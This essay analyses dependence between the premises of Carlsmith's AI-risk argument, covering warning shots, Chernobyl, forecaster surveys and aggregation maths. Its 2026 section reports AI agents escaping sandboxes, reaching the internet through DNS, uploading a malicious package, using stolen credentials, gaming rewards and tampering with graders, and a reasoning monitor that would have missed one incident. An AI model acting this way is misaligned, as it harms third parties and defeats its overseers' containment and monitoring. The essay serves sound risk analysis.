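Assuming independence overstates the probability if the danger is visible in more than one sixth of hard cases, and understates it if the danger is visible in fewer. At one sixth, the chance of deployment is 80% whether alignment is hard or easy, so the two premises are independent. The assumption can overstate the probability by more than it can understate it, because visible danger lowers the chance of deployment by 50 percentage points and hidden danger raises it by only 10.

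Caution before deployment also changes which dangers remain afterwards. If half of hard cases are visible, three quarters of those that reach deployment are hidden, because people stop most of the visible ones. A third premise might be that people would fail to stop the systems once they sought power. If its probability is 20% when the difficulty is visible, 70% when it is hidden and 45% when alignment is easy, its overall probability is 45% whether alignment is hard or easy. All three premises are true 13.8% of the time, but multiplying their marginal probabilities gives 13.0%. The first two premises are still negatively dependent, but the independent product is now slightly too low because the hard cases that reach deployment are mostly hidden, and people are more likely to fail to stop those.

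In this example, a danger counts as visible only if people act on it, which takes more than being able to detect it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning has to be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. If things get worse gradually, people may get used to each change. They may also disagree about whether an incident is a warning or just a bug that a patch will fix.

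### Would warning shots be enough?

Carlsmith gives several reasons for thinking it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots. Some only weaken the negative dependence, while others could make it positive. The version of the example in which half of hard cases are visible gives an idea of how strong each effect would need to be.

Warnings might lead to alignment research that still fails, or to no useful action. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, rejects the hope that small AI disasters will win easy support for safety measures. These possibilities weaken the negative dependence, but people can still hold back or recall a system they don't know how to fix. In the example, the chance that people deploy a visibly dangerous system would have to rise from 30% to above 70% before alignment being hard made deployment more likely.

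A fix might remove the symptoms and leave the cause. If developers penalize a system for lying, it might learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. This could reverse the dependence, because people would deploy the system with false confidence once the danger was hidden. In the example, the dependence reverses if such fixes hide more than two thirds of the visible cases, which brings the visible share below one sixth.

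More capable systems might also show fewer warning signs, whether or not they are better aligned, because they can predict what people will catch. People might then conclude that the earlier systems misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough. Carlsmith considers it possible that systems will misbehave openly only briefly or not at all, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it shouldn't get caught.

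This could also reverse the dependence, and it makes a lack of warnings less reassuring. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard, and that a visible warning never appears if it is easy. If half of hard cases give a warning, seeing none lowers the probability that alignment is hard to 25%. If only a tenth do, the probability falls only to 37.5%. But people may get better at detecting misbehavior, and laws passed after early warnings could stay in force after the warnings stop.

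Premise 4 needs only some deployed systems to do great damage, so the least cautious developer may decide the outcome even if most companies show restraint. Suppose five developers decide independently, each with the probabilities from the example. At least one of them deploys a visibly dangerous system 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a single developer. But at least one also deploys almost every time if alignment is easy, so deployment is still less likely if alignment is hard. The true probability that alignment is hard and someone deploys is 36.6%, while assuming independence gives 38.6%. This overstates the probability by a factor of about 1.05, compared with 1.2 for a single developer.

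A law that binds all five developers would have a much larger effect than five separate decisions, since it could stop them all at once. Treating the premises as independent is therefore more likely to greatly overstate the risk if warnings lead to enforceable rules than if they lead to voluntary restraint.

Carlsmith's last reason is the history of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on warming in the 1980s, but emissions have remained a problem. This is evidence that people can do too little about a danger they understand well, which again weakens the negative dependence. It doesn't suggest that the dependence is positive, because climate warnings haven't generally led people to emit more. Carlsmith also notes that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, so people might respond faster.

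In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares doubts that warnings would help, and he sees the response to COVID-19 as a bad sign. A commenter replied that governments might find it easier to regulate AI, because many US senators already want to break up large technology companies and the European Union's internet rules already influence other countries.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a response to early trouble might backfire. For example, an incident that shows how powerful AI has become might persuade a government to rush to build its own system. The early trouble would then make later premises more likely, even though everyone had noticed it.

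### Preventing a catastrophe or delaying it

Caution may delay the event a premise describes without preventing it. For example, companies might pause for two years after a warning shot and then deploy the same kind of system.

Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, and he says later dates would raise it. If an event is delayed past 2070, its premise counts as false, just as if people had prevented the event for good. Suppose that once people are using APS systems, premise 4 has a 5% chance of coming true each year. If they start in 2050, it has a 64% chance of coming true by 2070, and a two-year pause lowers this to 60%. If they start in 2065, the same pause lowers the chance from 23% to 14%.

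A short delay therefore looks like prevention mainly when APS systems arrive close to the deadline. If they arrive in the 2030s, a pause would have to last decades to change an estimate for 2070 much. With no deadline, a pause alone makes no difference in this example, because a 5% yearly risk that never falls will eventually lead to the damage in premise 4.

A delay can still prevent catastrophe if people use the time well. Suppose researchers also have a 3% chance each year of solving alignment for good. Without a pause, the damage comes before the solution about 63% of the time. If deployment stops for ten years while the research continues, researchers have a 26% chance of finding the solution during the pause, and the chance that the damage comes first falls to about 46%.

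But delay can also add to the danger. Carlsmith expects more groups to become able to build APS systems over time unless someone actively prevents it. If only the careful developers pause, less careful ones may catch up, and more groups may have to be persuaded to hold back by the end of the pause.

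## Do accidents and near misses in fact produce enough caution?

An accident is evidence of negative dependence only if the response to it makes people less likely to deploy a dangerous system later or to leave one uncorrected. News coverage, open letters and worried speeches aren't enough, because a company can still release the same system.

The response also has to make up for the higher risk that the accident reveals. Suppose a lab's next model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and the lab would deploy a misaligned model 90% of the time. The chance that it deploys a misaligned model is then 18%. Now an earlier model breaks into another company's computers. This raises the chance that the next model is misaligned to 40%, and the lab becomes careful enough to deploy a misaligned model only 60% of the time. Despite the added caution, the chance that it deploys a misaligned model has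 risen to 24%. To keep that chance at 18%, the lab would have had to cut the 90% to 45%.

The ideal test would compare many similar countries or companies, only some of which had an accident. Researchers have only rough substitutes for this test. They can compare how different countries reacted to the same nuclear accident, or check whether an AI company that responded to one incident went on to have another.

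### Reactors after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. A working paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, treats this sudden, unplanned event as a natural experiment. The accident slowed the worldwide growth in the number of nuclear plants, mainly through longer construction delays in democracies.

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* attributes the drop in new construction partly to worries about radiation and partly to other causes. Comparing countries helps separate fear from those other causes, because a cause that affected all countries equally can't explain why democracies slowed down more. The difference could still be due to another cause that happened to affect democracies more.

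The delays also led countries to keep older, less safe plants running for longer, so caution about new reactors prolonged the risk from existing ones. A forecaster who counted only the reactors that were never built would overestimate how much the response improved safety.

The slowdown in democracies was larger where a country had large fossil fuel reserves, which is a sign of political capture by energy groups, according to the working paper. If that interpretation is right, the reaction to an accident depends partly on who profits from restrictions. After an AI disaster, restrictions might be weaker if the most powerful industries all wanted development to continue.

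The Chernobyl accident changed fairly little about nuclear power in Ukraine itself. In 1990 the country's parliament voted for a five-year moratorium on expanding nuclear power, but it cancelled the moratorium in 1993 and three more reactors later started up, according to a Kennan Institute blog. Nuclear plants came to supply more than half of Ukraine's electricity. According to the blog, countries closer to Chernobyl seem, paradoxically, less affected by its memory.

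Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, having sped up its exit from nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the exit but calls it irreversible. Russia is building more reactors at home and abroad and still runs eight of the Chernobyl type, but its engineers have modernized those eight to fix the design flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. Premise 5 requires people to fail to correct the problem, and fixing a dangerous system makes that premise false just as surely as abandoning the system does.

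Forty years after the Chernobyl accident, more than 400 reactors operate in 31 countries and about 70 more are under construction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026). This revival suggests that a slowdown after an accident can be temporary even when the accident was very frightening. It doesn't prove that people forgot the lesson, since a country can build more reactors and make the new ones safer.

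Such an uneven response would do less to prevent an AI catastrophe than its average size suggests, because one careless developer may be enough. Take ten developers who each have an independent 20% chance of deploying a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so is 89%. If an accident leads five of them to halve their chance and the other five change nothing, the average chance falls by a quarter, but the chance that at least one deploys falls only to 81%. If all ten halved it, the figure would be 65%. (These numbers are invented.)

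### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

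OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

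In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, but judged the behavior misaligned. A break-in like this is one of the warning shots Carlsmith described.

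Both companies paused some of their work.

| Measure | Duration | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in late July | Two weeks | Training resumed with tighter security, and another agent escaped on September 20 |
| Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 | Less than six weeks | Evaluations had resumed by August 31 with new monitoring |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | "Several weeks" | Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments stayed paused |
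| OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models on September 20 | 11 days | Work resumed on October 1, and frontier training now runs without live internet access |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access for internal evaluations in October | No fixed length | The suspension covers evaluations, not the development of new models |

The dates for Anthropic come from its first disclosure in July and from its publications *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The last of these followed further cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

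The delay from the pauses hardly changes the risk. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days. In the earlier example, where premise 4 has a 5% chance of coming true each year from 2050 to 2070, removing 25 days of risk lowers the 64% total by about 0.1 percentage points. The pauses could make a real difference only through what the companies changed before they resumed.

### Whether the fixes worked

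OpenAI announced its first set of fixes on August 18, but another agent escaped on September 20. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it discovered that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case, its argument that the training was safe, that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

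Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) describes how the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The same company had another failure of the same general kind within five weeks of the announcement.

It was a much smaller failure, though, with one agent questioning a chatbot, whereas in July hundreds had attacked a company. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The first response may therefore have made incidents less severe without stopping them, but two incidents are too few to rule out luck. There may also have been others, since Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September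 19 and 20.

The second response went further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported in November that frontier training no longer has live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI requires safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also had its strongest models attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks.

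This is better than closing only the gap the last agent used. It is still mostly containment, which makes an escape from OpenAI's test environments less likely but does less about how a model behaves once customers are using it. The safety cases are also less demanding than their name suggests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

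### Changes to the models themselves

Anthropic has better evidence, from smaller warnings than the break-ins, that caution can change how models behave. In February, its researchers saw a model in training learn to game its rewards, and they rolled back three days of training. In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on changes to its production environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

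To see what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much.

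This is the only evidence from 2026 with a proper comparison group, and it suggests that acting on early warnings can prevent serious misbehavior. It probably exaggerates the benefit, because Anthropic trained the model on known bad environments, while a careless developer would use a mix of good and bad ones. The checks also weren't sufficient, and Anthropic suspects that faults it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

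Anthropic also tested how its models behave in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This drop would be strong evidence of negative dependence if the incidents had caused it, but Anthropic suspects that updated training environments explain much of the improvement, and it had started overhauling those environments months before it knew about any of the incidents. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to the real world.

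If newer models are safer, pausing them could have the same drawback as delaying new reactors, because customers would keep using the older models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withdrew a model from existing users in response to its incidents. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was writing safety practices for them. OpenAI's September pause didn't affect ChatGPT.

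New releases also continued. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet this threshold. The company strengthened its safeguards instead of cancelling the release, and a version of Astra is now public. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies' approach to slowing down that "neither is stopping."

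Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in appearing careful, but outside groups have begun to check them. Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an investigation of at least eight weeks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Transluce and two other groups would examine its safeguards from inside the company.

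### What governments have done

Both companies have argued that they can't slow the field down alone. Anthropic distinguishes decisions within one company from coordination across the industry, and wants a verifiable way to coordinate "as soon as possible". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as a reason for governments to require stronger security. These requests reduce the risk only if governments act on them.

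So far governments have mostly made proposals and promises. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. The original bill would bind every American developer, but it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

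Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts could make one company's warnings more useful to others, as OpenAI's disclosure was to Anthropic, but nothing in the text would stop a signer from deploying a dangerous system.

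On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he can't require them to do so.

The White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic told it that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Better security may prevent some incidents, but it doesn't determine whether a company may build or release a model.

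It is too early to conclude that governments won't do more. Legislation usually takes longer than the few months that have passed since July, and Ukraine's parliament didn't vote for its moratorium until four years after Chernobyl. But a slow response helps only if it comes before AI systems become too powerful to correct.

### Warnings that people miss

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but left out the set that contained the incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

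Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the harmful behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

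The incidents have in some ways made later warnings more visible, since both companies now watch their models more closely. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that trend continues, a smaller share of dangerous behavior will produce a visible warning. In the earlier deployment example, hard alignment made deployment less likely only if more than one sixth of hard cases were visible. Nobody knows the real share, and the 2026 record can't show whether it is above such a threshold, because the record contains only the incidents that people found.

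### How strong a link the record supports

The record supports a modest negative link for premise 4, that deployed systems seek power and do great damage. Warnings led two leading companies to improve their containment within weeks, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that acting on earlier signs can make models behave better. But the companies soon resumed frontier development, and no new law requires less careful developers to hold back. Forecasters who start from Carlsmith's 65% shouldn't lower it just because there have been warning shots, since he already expected a good number of them when he chose that figure.

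There is little sign that the incidents weakened the incentives in premise 2. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to coordinate with their rivals, but kept building more capable models in the meantime.

The evidence on premise 5, that people fail to stop the power-seeking, is less direct. None of the 2026 incidents came close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, and people might respond much more strongly to one that did. Chernobyl is a better guide to how countries react to a disaster, and it supports a larger negative link than the 2026 incidents do. Some countries responded substantially and others weakly, and part of the response was temporary. In the earlier example where the other five premises were as positively dependent as possible, a public reaction had to cut the probability of premise 5 from 40% to about 13% to cancel the understatement. Neither the nuclear record nor the events of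 2026 shows that people would respond that strongly, especially if every country with a capable developer had to take part.

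## What do forecasters' answers show about dependence between premises?

Forecasters who give one of Carlsmith's premises a high probability may tend to give the others high probabilities too. That would be a correlation between people's answers, not dependence between the premises themselves. If every forecaster in the example with two world types gave the same correct answers, the answers wouldn't be correlated, but the premises would still be strongly dependent. Conversely, answers might be correlated only because some forecasters are more pessimistic than others.

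### When disagreement is evidence about the world

Correlated answers are evidence about the premises if we treat each forecaster as a hypothesis about the world. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six premises a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and another gives each a 99% chance. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives a risk of 0.0001% for the first and 94% for the second. Someone who thinks one of them is right, but has no idea which, should put the risk at the average of those two results, or 47%. If we instead average their answers for each premise, we get 54.5% every time, and multiplying those averages gives 2.6%.

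Each time a premise comes true, we should give more weight to the more worried forecaster, as in the earlier example of the skeptic and the rival view, but multiplying the forecasters' average probabilities for each premise keeps the weights equal.

Multiplying average answers can also overstate the forecasters' average risk estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to premises 1 to 3 and 10% to premises 4 to 6, and another does the reverse. Each forecaster's answers multiply to 0.1%, so the average of the two products is also 0.1%, but multiplying their average answers gives 2.6%.

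This reasoning assumes that a forecaster who is wrong about one premise is probably wrong about others. That is plausible for someone who doubts everything AI researchers say, but less so for someone who underestimated premise 1 because they knew little about computer chips. Not knowing about chips doesn't affect how well they can judge governments.

Differences between forecasters' answers also can't reveal a dependence that all the forecasters accept. If they all expect a trillion-dollar disaster to bring strict laws, they will all lower their probability for premise 5. Every answer will reflect the negative dependence, but it won't produce any correlation between the answers.

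### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's argument and estimate its premises, and Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nine gave a number for each of the six premises. The table lists their answers and the products calculated from them.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall estimate given |
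|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
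| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The average of the nine products is:

(43.5 + 30.0 + 11.4 + 9.0 + 3.5 + 2.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.0) / 9 = 11.2%

Averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying gives half as much:

0.619 × 0.672 × 0.522 × 0.576 × 0.533 × 0.838 = 5.6%

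The next table shows where the factor of two comes from. The first row weights all nine reviewers equally for every premise. In the second row, each reviewer's weight depends on how likely they thought the earlier premises were.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 5.6% |
| Weights updated after each premise | 62% | 64% | 62% | 66% | 74% | 94% | 11.2% |

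The largest change is an increase in the probability of premise 5. If premises 1 to 4 came true, the world would look much more like the one Kokotajlo and Lifland expect than the one Thorstad expects, so their answers should count for more. The probability of premise 2 falls slightly, because some reviewers who thought APS systems very likely to be feasible saw only moderate incentives to build them.

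The factor of two depends on a few people's answers. Without Kokotajlo and Thorstad, the most and least worried of the nine, the average product is 8.2% and the product of the average answers is 5.7%, a ratio of 1.4. Soares isn't in the table because he merged several premises. Adding him, with his merged numbers split evenly, gives 17.7% and 7.8%, a ratio of 2.3.

A blogger who argues that step-by-step estimates are usually too low converted the reviewers' answers to log-odds, which spread out probabilities near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of at least 13 positive ones would have been 0.4%.

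He added that readers should put very little trust in this test. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of them. He also left out one reviewer and split Soares's merged numbers evenly, which makes Soares's answers to several premises look alike. He also asked himself whether he would have included the table if it hadn't supported his view.

### The superforecasters

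The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) the same questions. They first answered alone, in September 2022. Twenty gave a number for every premise, so we can repeat the calculation.

The average of the forecasters' 20 products is 1.5%. Their average answers to the six premises are 61%, 79%, 51%, 33%, 18% and 61%, which multiply to 0.9%. The first figure is about 1.7 times the second, not far from the reviewers' ratio of 2.0.

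But more than half of the total comes from one forecaster, whose product was 16%. Without that person, the average product is 0.71% and the product of the average answers is 0.70%, so the difference disappears. If we also leave out the next most worried forecaster, the average product is 0.6 times the product of the average answers, as we would expect from negative dependence.

The pairwise correlations don't support positive dependence either. Only six of the 15 are positive for the superforecasters, compared with 12 of 15 for the nine reviewers. (Both counts use the probabilities themselves, since several superforecasters answered 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds.)

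So the correlation seems to depend on who is answering. The reviewers included well-known pessimists and skeptics about AI risk, who probably disagree about something general, such as how well society copes with new dangers. The superforecasters were often worried about some premises and relaxed about others. After they had debated the questions and other superforecasters had joined in, their medians in May 2023 followed this pattern too:

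| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% |
| 4 | 65% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% |

The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. This pattern fits the view that people will build dangerous systems but keep them under control. It is hard to explain by general optimism or pessimism.

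Some of the superforecasters may also have misread the questions. Their first answers to premise 6, that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Anyone who answered 0.1% may have been estimating the chance of the whole catastrophe. Leaving out premise 6 lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.3, so it doesn't strengthen the case for positive dependence.

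### Products and overall estimates

If people condition too little on the earlier premises, multiplying their probabilities should give a lower figure than their direct estimates of the catastrophe. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers reported such a gap. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities multiplied to 43.5%, but he put the risk at 65%, citing the multiple-stage fallacy as part of the reason. Ben Garfinkel wrote in a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he was surprised to get only 0.4%, since he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He was sympathetic to the idea that the number of steps had biased his answer downwards.

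These gaps don't prove that the products were wrong. Garfinkel's direct guess may have been too high, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen. The other reviewers' overall estimates were close to their products, but this is little evidence that the products were right, because the reviewers may have got their overall estimates by multiplying.

The same problem affects the superforecasters. Among the 18 who gave a single overall number, the average was 2.6%, while the products of their premise probabilities averaged 1.6%. Two people account for the whole difference. One had a product of 0.007% and an overall estimate of 5%, and the other had a product of 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%. Both gave an overall estimate identical to their answer for premise 5, so they may have repeated that answer instead of judging the catastrophe directly. Without them,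 the overall estimates average 1.7% and the products average 1.8%.

In May 2023 the median overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the six medians in the table. Medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do, because the median for each premise can come from a different person and the product may match nobody's view. The gap therefore may not mean that multiplying the premises understates the risk. In the first round, the product of the premise medians was 0.9%, higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%.

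Good Judgment also asked about the risk without dividing it into six premises. The superforecasters' medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it exists by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it ruins humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% product for the six premises. Part of the gap comes from the later deadline, since a catastrophe in 2150 would count here but not in Carlsmith's argument. The questions were also worded differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to under-conditioning.

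The final section of the superforecasters' survey mentioned that forecasters might fail to account for correlations between the premises, and asked whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly.

### Mixing answers from different people

In 2022, a health economist used forecasters' answers to argue that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. He surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions had no 2070 deadline and covered only AI that people had lost control of, so the results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

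He multiplied the average answers to each question and got 18.7%. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasters, drawing a respondent at random for each question and using that person's answer. The average of their products was 1.6%.

Both figures use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root for *n* estimates, and convert the result back to a probability. Very low estimates lower this average a lot. The simple mean of 20% and 0.0002% is about 10%, but their geometric mean of odds is 0.07%.

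Mixing the answers removes any correlation between them, because an artificial forecaster who is pessimistic about one premise is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. The economist acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When a commenter suggested keeping each respondent's answers together, he calculated the results that way as well:

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
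|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together makes the simple mean 1.8 times as high, similar to the ratios for Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters. The comparison is a little rough because some respondents skipped questions. The economist thought the correlation might roughly halve his result, but he didn't consider this a fatal problem when forecasters disagree by factors of ten or more.

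The table also shows that ignoring correlation is only a small part of why his estimate was so low. Even with each person's answers kept together, the geometric mean of odds is 2.3%. The type of average matters more, because a geometric mean of odds lets a few very low answers dominate. When he dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the result for the artificial forecasters rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

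Which average is better depends on what the estimates represent. One forecasting researcher usually recommends the geometric mean of odds because it did well in two large comparisons of past forecasts, but he recommends the simple mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. His exception applies here if each forecaster's estimates represent a separate hypothesis about the world.

To see why, suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 98% of the time or one that lands heads 2% of the time. Your chance of winning is 49% with the first kind of biased coin and 1% with the second. Over many such bets you would win 25% of the time, which is the simple mean of those two chances. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, and anyone who used it to price the bets would turn down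 profitable ones.

### What uncertainty does to the mean and the median

The team that built a computer model of Carlsmith's argument explained the economist's result with a formula. Let x and y be the probabilities of two premises, each assuming any earlier premise is true, and suppose we are unsure of both. If E stands for the mean over everything they might be, then:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

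Suppose x and y are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If they vary independently, their product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The product's median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, which equals the product of their means (50% × 50%). If x and y are instead always both low or both high, their covariance of 0.16 raises the mean to 41%.

Spread alone in the premises' probabilities therefore lowers the median of their product without changing the mean, while positive covariance between them raises the mean. The economist's method kept the spread but removed the covariance, then summarized the products with an average that behaves more like the median than the mean.

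To isolate the effect of spread, the team replaced each of Carlsmith's six numbers with a range of possible values and gradually widened the ranges. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean fell very slightly, but only because they held each input's median fixed instead of its mean. They treated the six inputs as independent, although they thought the real covariances probably weren't zero, so their model leaves out whatever positive dependence would add to the mean.

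They concluded that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion, because someone who wants the probability of catastrophe needs the mean. The economist had borrowed his method from a 2018 paper about why we see no alien civilizations. Spread matters there because the paper estimates how likely it is that our galaxy contains no other civilization we could detect. That probability depends on how often the estimated number of civilizations falls below one, and a wider spread makes this happen more often even if the mean stays the same.

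The illusion also reverses if an argument lists things that must go right. When survival depends on six uncertain conditions, widening the ranges lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. The same uncertainty can make AI look safer or more dangerous, depending only on whether the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure or of success.

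## Which way do the best-known step-by-step estimates err?

Carlsmith's 5% is probably somewhat too low, even though he made each probability conditional on the earlier premises and his reasons include both positive and negative dependence. The same goes for two later estimates: a blogger's 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work arrives by 2043. A reader can judge which way an estimate still errs by checking whether the author conditioned the numbers, which kinds of dependence the numbers already include, and what the author overlooked or counted twice.

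### Carlsmith's numbers, premise by premise

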